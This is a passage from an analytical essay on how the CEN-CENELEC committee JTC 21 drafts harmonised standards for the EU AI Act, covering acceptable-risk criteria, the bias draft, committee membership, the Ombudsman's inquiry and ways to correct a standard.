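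JTC 21 revised this scope shortly before the draft went to public enquiry. In February 2026, ETUC described the draft as covering risks that could affect "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", but noted that a new scope was awaiting approval. By May, CEN-CENELEC had excluded risks that organisations themselves face and limited the scope to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure now counts only when it can affect one of these three. The revision removes the ambiguity that had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001. It also drops most of what the *Ethics Guidelines* call societal and environmental well-being.

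Letting providers set the level of acceptable risk can produce inconsistent results. Two companies might sell the same recruitment tool under different names. The tool wrongly rejects 14 per cent of qualified women and 8 per cent of qualified men, a gap of 6 percentage points. If one company decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 2 points and the other up to 10, the tool would fail at the first and pass at the second, even though both measured it in the same way and got the same figures.

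The draft limits this freedom somewhat. A provider needs a policy for setting its criteria, and an annex discusses the objective evidence behind them. The provider must also take account of the "state of the art", meaning what people in the field generally accept as good practice. If rival tools achieve a gap of 3 points, the second company will struggle to defend 10. The state of the art is therefore a threshold that moves with the industry. How well it protects applicants depends on how good most of the industry's tools are, and it protects them badly if every tool on the market has the same fault.

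It is strange to let a provider decide how much discrimination it will tolerate while forbidding it to choose its safeguards from a list on the grounds that this would be arbitrary. The drafters could reply that nobody else can decide, because no single limit would suit every use the standard covers and a technical committee has less authority than a parliament to set one. These are good reasons to leave the limit out of a general standard, but not to let the provider set it, since the provider profits from a lenient one.

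In most cases, no outsider will check the provider's decision about which risks are acceptable until after the product goes on sale. Smith explains that providers of most high-risk systems can assess their own conformity, and that only certain biometric systems need assessment by an outside body. An authority can later inspect the provider's risk records and challenge its criteria, but until then the provider decides what counts as acceptable.

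### Bias that nobody intended

JTC 21 is covering bias in a separate draft, prEN 18283, which defines concepts and measures of bias and sets requirements for assessing and treating it. The draft covers bias in the data that developers use to build and test a system, and bias from the algorithm's design. According to ETUC's summary, it applies to bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, "in line with their specifications for the AI system". The summary does not mention any limit on how large a difference between groups may be.

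There is a good reason to exclude intended bias. Under ISO's neutral definition, even a good spam filter is biased, because it handles spam differently from other email. If a committee kept that definition and told providers to treat all bias, providers would have to stop their products from working as intended. Excluding intended differences avoids this without requiring the committee to define unfairness.

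But it is not always clear whether a bias was intended. An employer might ask for a tool that favours applicants with unbroken employment. The tool then rejects more women than men, because more women have taken time off to look after children. The employer intended the preference but not the gap between the sexes. If the gap counts as unintended, the draft applies, and the provider has to assess the gap and perhaps reduce it. If the draft excludes the gap because it follows from the specification, a provider could avoid the standard by writing the cause of the bias into the product description.

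The wording of the final standard could settle this by following European discrimination law. Under that law, an employer can discriminate indirectly without meaning to, by applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group without a good enough justification. A standard that follows the law should therefore cover the gap, whatever the employer intended. Someone would still have to decide whether the employer's reason for wanting unbroken employment was good enough, and choose between competing measures of fairness.

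### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Acceptability is central to these drafts, which strengthens Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's 2024 argument that the EU, in the AI Act, conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The EU promises trustworthy AI, but the Act provides a system for sorting AI by risk and reducing the risks to an acceptable level. After reviewing research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector, Laux and colleagues concluded that equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk oversimplifies trust. They think the EU is overselling what its law can do, and that people may end up trusting AI more or less than it deserves.

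Trustworthiness is different from acceptable risk. A film recommender that suggests dull films poses no risk worth regulating, but nobody should trust it to choose a film. A planning tool for a rare and dangerous operation may carry risks that doctors would never accept in routine surgery, but its maker may still deserve a surgeon's trust if the maker has tested the tool carefully and been honest about every danger.

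The best defence of the Act is that it never equates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. Its requirements are a means of promoting trustworthy AI, not a definition of it. On this reading, acceptable risk is only a condition for selling a product. Similarly, when the state issues a driving licence, it accepts the risk of letting someone drive, but parents still decide whether to let that person drive their children. The Act also requires logs, instructions and human oversight, which help people judge a system for themselves.

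This answer works as a reading of the law, but it limits what meeting the standards can show. If acceptable risk is only a condition of sale, a provider that meets the standards has shown only that its product is legal, and officials should not call the product trustworthy AI without further evidence. The answer also assumes that a reasonably independent judge decides what is acceptable, as an examiner does for a driving licence. Under the risk draft, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its own product meets that threshold, and an inspector may review the assessment afterwards. A job applicant deciding whether to trust the company behind a recruitment tool would be relying on that company's own view of how much harm is acceptable.

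The drafters could fix part of this without defining trustworthiness. They could require providers to publish their criteria, so that applicants, unions and competitors could compare a company that tolerates a gap of 2 points with one that tolerates 10. They could also require consultation on the criteria, which the quality management draft only suggests. Either change would leave the decision with the provider but make a self-serving choice harder to hide.

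### Values, drafting and test methods

One way to classify these disputes is by what would end them. Better wording would end a dispute about drafting, and better evidence would end one about test methods. If the parties would still disagree after both, the dispute is about values.

| Dispute | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| Whether risk means harm to people or effects on a company's objectives | Values, but the Act had already decided |
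| How the standards refer to each other | Drafting |
| Whether quality includes customers' expectations | Drafting |
| Whether providers must consult affected people before launch | Values, and cost |
| How likely a system is to interfere with a right | Test methods |
| How large a gap between groups is acceptable | Values |
| Whether bias that follows from a specification counts as intended | Drafting first, then values |

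The dispute over risk began as a question of values, about whether a company should care more about its own objectives or about the people it affects. Once the legislature had written a law to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, the Commission only had to ask which definition of risk matched that law. This suggests that a committee can standardise a contested word without much trouble if someone with the authority to choose between its meanings has already done so. "Acceptable" has proved harder to standardise because the legislature did not choose a meaning for it.

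Better test methods would help with rights, but they also have drawbacks. The quality management draft advises providers to measure a system's effects on people only if those people know the risks of the test and have expressly agreed to it. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the results could miss the groups with most reason to be suspicious. A provider could get more accurate figures by testing on people without asking them, but whether it should is again a dispute about values.

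The speed of drafting is weaker evidence of conceptual disagreement than it seems. EN 18286, the quality management standard, went from a failed vote to adoption in under six months, which suggests that most of the 1,288 comments raised problems an editor could fix. The bias standard, prEN 18283, was much slower. In February 2026, when the quality management draft had already been through public enquiry, experts were still adjusting the bias draft after a three-day workshop in Delft, and hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June. Disagreement about fairness does not necessarily explain the delay, because prEN 18284, the draft on the quality of datasets, went through the same workshop and had the same target date, and few people would call the completeness of a dataset an essentially contested concept.

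## Who takes part in drafting and who can overrule the result

JTC 21 has left providers to settle some disputes about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, but it has to settle others itself, including what counts as bias and whether companies must consult workers. If no argument can show that one conception of fairness or trustworthiness is correct, the losing side can ask why it should accept the committee's choice. A common answer is that the choice came from a fair procedure.

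### What a fair procedure can settle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described situations in which a fair procedure makes its result fair, whatever the result is. In gambling, for example, any division of the winnings is fair if the bets are fair and nobody cheats. He added that people must actually carry out the procedure, and can't justify a result by saying that a fair game could have produced it.

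Gamblers choose to play, but job applicants never agreed to let a standards committee decide how often a recruitment tool may wrongly reject them. Some results would also be wrong even if the vote was fair, such as a standard that let the tool reject every woman. A fair procedure can therefore justify a choice only between options that reasonable people could defend, such as two well-supported measures of fairness.

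Even a fairly drafted standard can give people a reason to comply without giving them a reason to agree with it. A parliament that sets a speed limit of 50 km/h gives drivers a reason to obey it, but does not establish that 50 is what "safe" means. A driver can obey the limit while campaigning for 30. Similarly, a standard could bind providers of recruitment tools while leaving applicants free to call a certified tool untrustworthy.

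To have this authority, the procedure must include the people who bear the consequences, or someone who can speak for them. The drafters must publicly explain their choices so that outsiders can judge the reasons. The losing side must also be able to reopen the question when it has new evidence or more support.

### Two counts of the committee's members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that even the list on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Both available estimates of the committee's make-up are therefore indirect.

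One estimate comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, or whom others clearly described as involved, and added a few names from other online sources. The other estimate comes from a questionnaire by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which the Commission cited in its reply to the Ombudsman.

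| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Source | Online profiles and posts | Experts' own answers |
| People counted | 143 | Not given |
| Companies and consultancies | 54 and 24 people, together 55% | Not given |
| Academia | 23 people, including think tanks (16%) | Part of a combined majority |
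| Civil society | 13 people (9%) | Part of a combined majority |
| Combined majority | Companies and consultancies | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

The European Commission has taken both positions on whether industry holds a majority in JTC 21. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It also said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the Observatory had found fewer than three-quarters of them. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that groups other than industry made up more than half, but did not say how many experts had answered the questionnaire.

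Membership may have changed between the two counts, but the categories alone could explain the difference. The Observatory grouped consultants with companies, whereas a self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire might have chosen "independent". In the Observatory's sample, 65 people belonged to neither a company nor a consultancy. If only seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the other side would have had 72 of the 143 people, a bare majority. (This assumes that the 29 people outside the Observatory's four groups would also count as non-industry.)

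It isn't obvious which side consultants belong on, because they don't have to disclose their clients. Some may work mainly for large technology companies and others for small firms or public bodies. Disclosure could resolve much of this disagreement.

Both samples may also be skewed. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership of the committee online, although the Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention it. Experts from consumer groups may be more willing than busy engineers to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness. These biases would make the two results differ in the direction observed.

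The two counts differ less on the groups that speak for people affected by AI. Civil society was 9 per cent of the Observatory's sample, and the Commission reached its majority only by adding civil society to three other groups. University engineers and civil servants may be independent of industry, but that does not mean they represent people affected by AI, such as rejected job applicants.

### Who has the time and the votes

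Membership figures are also a poor guide to who writes the text. An official active in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A representative of a non-profit organisation said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

National standards bodies hold the votes, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has a branch. Industry made up more than half of the French AI committee, while civil society made up 4 per cent. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members came from industry.

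One expert described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". That expert was anonymous, but Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a similar experience on the record. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position its national committee agreed. Several interviewees were critics of the process, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the published lists of national committees.

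European law recognises four organisations as representatives of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. They have the right to take part but not to vote. The EU funds their standards work in every field, not only AI. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year, and ETUC, which represents workers, receives an average of €366,000.

These organisations have more influence than their lack of a vote suggests. The small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But a union that wanted to require companies to consult workers could only argue for that rule, while the national bodies voted on the text. Welfare claimants, who can lose their income because of a fraud model, have no recognised organisation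 of their own.

JTC 21 therefore only partly meets the condition of inclusion. Representatives of the people affected can join the discussion if they have enough time and money, but they have little power over the decision.

### The case for drafting by industry

The Commission argues that industry's central role is reasonable because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes detailed technical knowledge, and because companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It adds that far more civil society experts work on the AI standards than on those for other safety laws.

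Much of the relevant knowledge is hard to find outside industry. An engineer who has built recruitment tools may know which faults appear in testing and which appear only after launch. Without that knowledge, a committee could write a test that faulty tools pass. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who criticises the process, told the Observatory that leaving technical details out of the law has some advantage, but she objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights.

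Industry doesn't always get its way. An expert who sat on both the European and the international AI committees told the Observatory that large technology companies had pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. According to the Observatory, the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The European committee, JTC 21, eventually went through the ISO text line by line and kept what fitted the AI Act. The same expert said nobody on the international committee had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 considered it for use under a law.

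This is encouraging, but the Commission had also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The episode may therefore be better evidence for having an outside authority that can refuse a standard than for having a balanced committee.

The argument from expertise is also stronger for some decisions than for others. It is a good reason to let engineers decide how to measure wrongful rejections, but building the tool gives them no special insight into how many wrongful rejections applicants should have to tolerate. A committee could recruit its technical experts from industry and still leave such limits to someone else.

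### Two judgments and the secrecy of drafts

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about faulty crushed stone in an Irish building, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry, notes that the Commission must therefore subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

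Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint on these judgments. It argued that if the standards are law and the Commission oversees their development, the Commission must ensure that the process is open and democratic. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

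The 2024 judgment was about finished standards, as the Commission says, so it does not require the Commission to release drafts. The public may still have a strong interest in seeing them. Like a draft standard, a bill has no legal effect, yet parliaments publish bills because people want to influence them before they become law. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

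The commercial argument is also stronger for draft standards than for lists of experts' employers. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so a free draft might reduce their sales, but publishing the lists would not. In January 2025 the Commission also cited data protection as a reason for withholding participant lists. That is a more serious objection, though the committee could ask experts to agree to publication when they join.

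CEN and CENELEC have been more open about AI than they usually are. They point to a committee website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But commenters cannot see how the committee weighed their comments against the others. Even the Commission considers EN 18286, the quality management standard, to be part of EU law now, yet the answers to comments on its draft are still confidential. The process falls furthest short of a fair procedure here, because an applicant who reads the rule cannot find out why the committee chose it over the alternatives.

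### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September with thirteen questions and a request to inspect documents. The Commission had told the Observatory in January that it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho thought this position was hard to reconcile with the case law.

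In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. It rejected the rules for expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose their expertise. This is a good reason not to exclude people with an interest, but it is not an argument against disclosing their interests. JTC 21 could keep a company's engineer as a member and publish the company's name.

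Anjinho wrote in April that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to include people but left important questions about transparency unanswered. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. She found no maladministration, according to the official summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also stressed transparency and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

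Both sides can claim some support from the Ombudsman, who found no maladministration by the Commission but shared the Observatory's main concern. The finding is about the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21's procedure is fair enough to bind people who disagree with the result. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and they are addressed to the Commission, which can only encourage two private organisations to act on them.

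### The faster procedure

In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC said that work on the AI standards would continue into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). That October, their technical boards allowed standards to skip the final vote after a successful enquiry. They also asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, where most of the discussion normally takes place, would then receive each draft "for information and final comments", according to CEN and CENELEC.

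The leaders of several of the projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they asked for the consensus process to be restored and considered that handpicked drafting groups broke the organisations' own rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* argues that companies and governments accept standards because they are reached by consensus, and that abandoning consensus tests worldwide confidence in Europe's standards.

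CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that every draft would still go to public enquiry. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair had taken the experts' concerns into account when planning how to apply the measures. The organisations therefore did not abandon consensus entirely.

The change still affects some participants more than others. In standards work, consensus requires only that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a point of substance. This gives some leverage to organisations without a vote, such as unions, which can hold up a draft by objecting in a working group until the others deal with their objection. They have less leverage when a small group finishes the draft elsewhere and sends it round for final comments. National bodies lose less, since they still vote at the enquiry, but they can no longer check before publication how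 the committee handled their comments.

The vote on EN 18286 suggests that these later stages are worth having. According to ETUC, the working group had agreed unanimously on the draft that the national bodies then did not approve. Agreement among the active experts was a poor guide to what the national bodies would accept. The failed vote also shows a limit of the faster procedure, because JTC 21 could no longer use it and had to go through the comments.

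### How outsiders can correct a standard

Once a standard has left JTC 21, other institutions have a few ways to correct it.

| Means | When it applies | Who can start it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cite | Before citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | European Commission |
| Common specifications | If adequate standards are missing | European Commission | European Commission, with a committee of member states |
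| Formal objection | After citation | A member state or the European Parliament | European Commission |

After a formal objection, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so it will often be judging its own earlier decision. Rejected applicants, unions and equality bodies cannot start any of these procedures, but they can try to persuade a government or members of the Parliament to object.

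The grounds for a formal objection are also narrow, because a member state or the Parliament has to argue that the standard doesn't entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. Suppose a cited standard lets each provider decide how large a gap between men and women to accept, and the Parliament thinks providers are accepting too large a gap. The Parliament would have to show that the AI Act requires a smaller one, which is difficult because the Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable". Formal objections are therefore better suited to correcting legal mistakes than to reopening choices about values.

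The Commission faces the same limit when it decides whether to cite a standard, because it has no say over technical content that is consistent with the law. It could refuse to cite a standard on bias that ignored one of the Act's requirements, but it would have less reason to refuse one that addressed them all using a questionable measure of fairness.

Common specifications give the Commission more freedom because it would write the rules itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, one ground for using them is that the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights concerns. A fairness measure chosen this way would have a clearer author than one from JTC 21, and the Parliament could question the responsible commissioner about it. The Commission would lose some of the practical knowledge that companies bring, though it could still consult them.

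This power matters even if the Commission never uses it. Refusing to cite a standard leaves providers without a presumption of conformity, and after two missed deadlines the Commission will be under pressure to accept whatever standard it receives. A threat to refuse would be more credible if the Commission had a replacement ready, but in February 2026 it suggested only that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

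Courts offer a slower route. A person can sue after a certified system has harmed them, for example by rejecting their job application, and the national court can then ask the EU Court of Justice what the standard means, as an Irish court did in a case about crushed stone.

### The proposal to change the rules

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to Regulation 1025/2012, which sets the EU's rules on standardisation. The consumer organisation BEUC had already asked, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), for a regulation that reflects the special status of harmonised standards as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to be able to specify whether the European standards bodies should draft a standard alone or with ISO and IEC. It also wanted new product laws to be checked so that they don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC told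 member states how they saw their role after the revision, according to the Council of the European Union's *CEN-CENELEC role in the ESS after the Revision of 1025/2012* (2025).

The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so JTC 21 will probably finish many of its first standards under the existing rules. Legislation could still require openness, which the Ombudsman's suggestions can only encourage. A duty to publish experts' employers and consultants' clients would cost little and would do much to show who sits on the committee. A duty to publish the answers to enquiry comments would give people whose comments were rejected reasons they could examine and challenge. Giving consumer groups and unions a vote would be a much larger change, because it would end the national standards bodies' sole control over the result.
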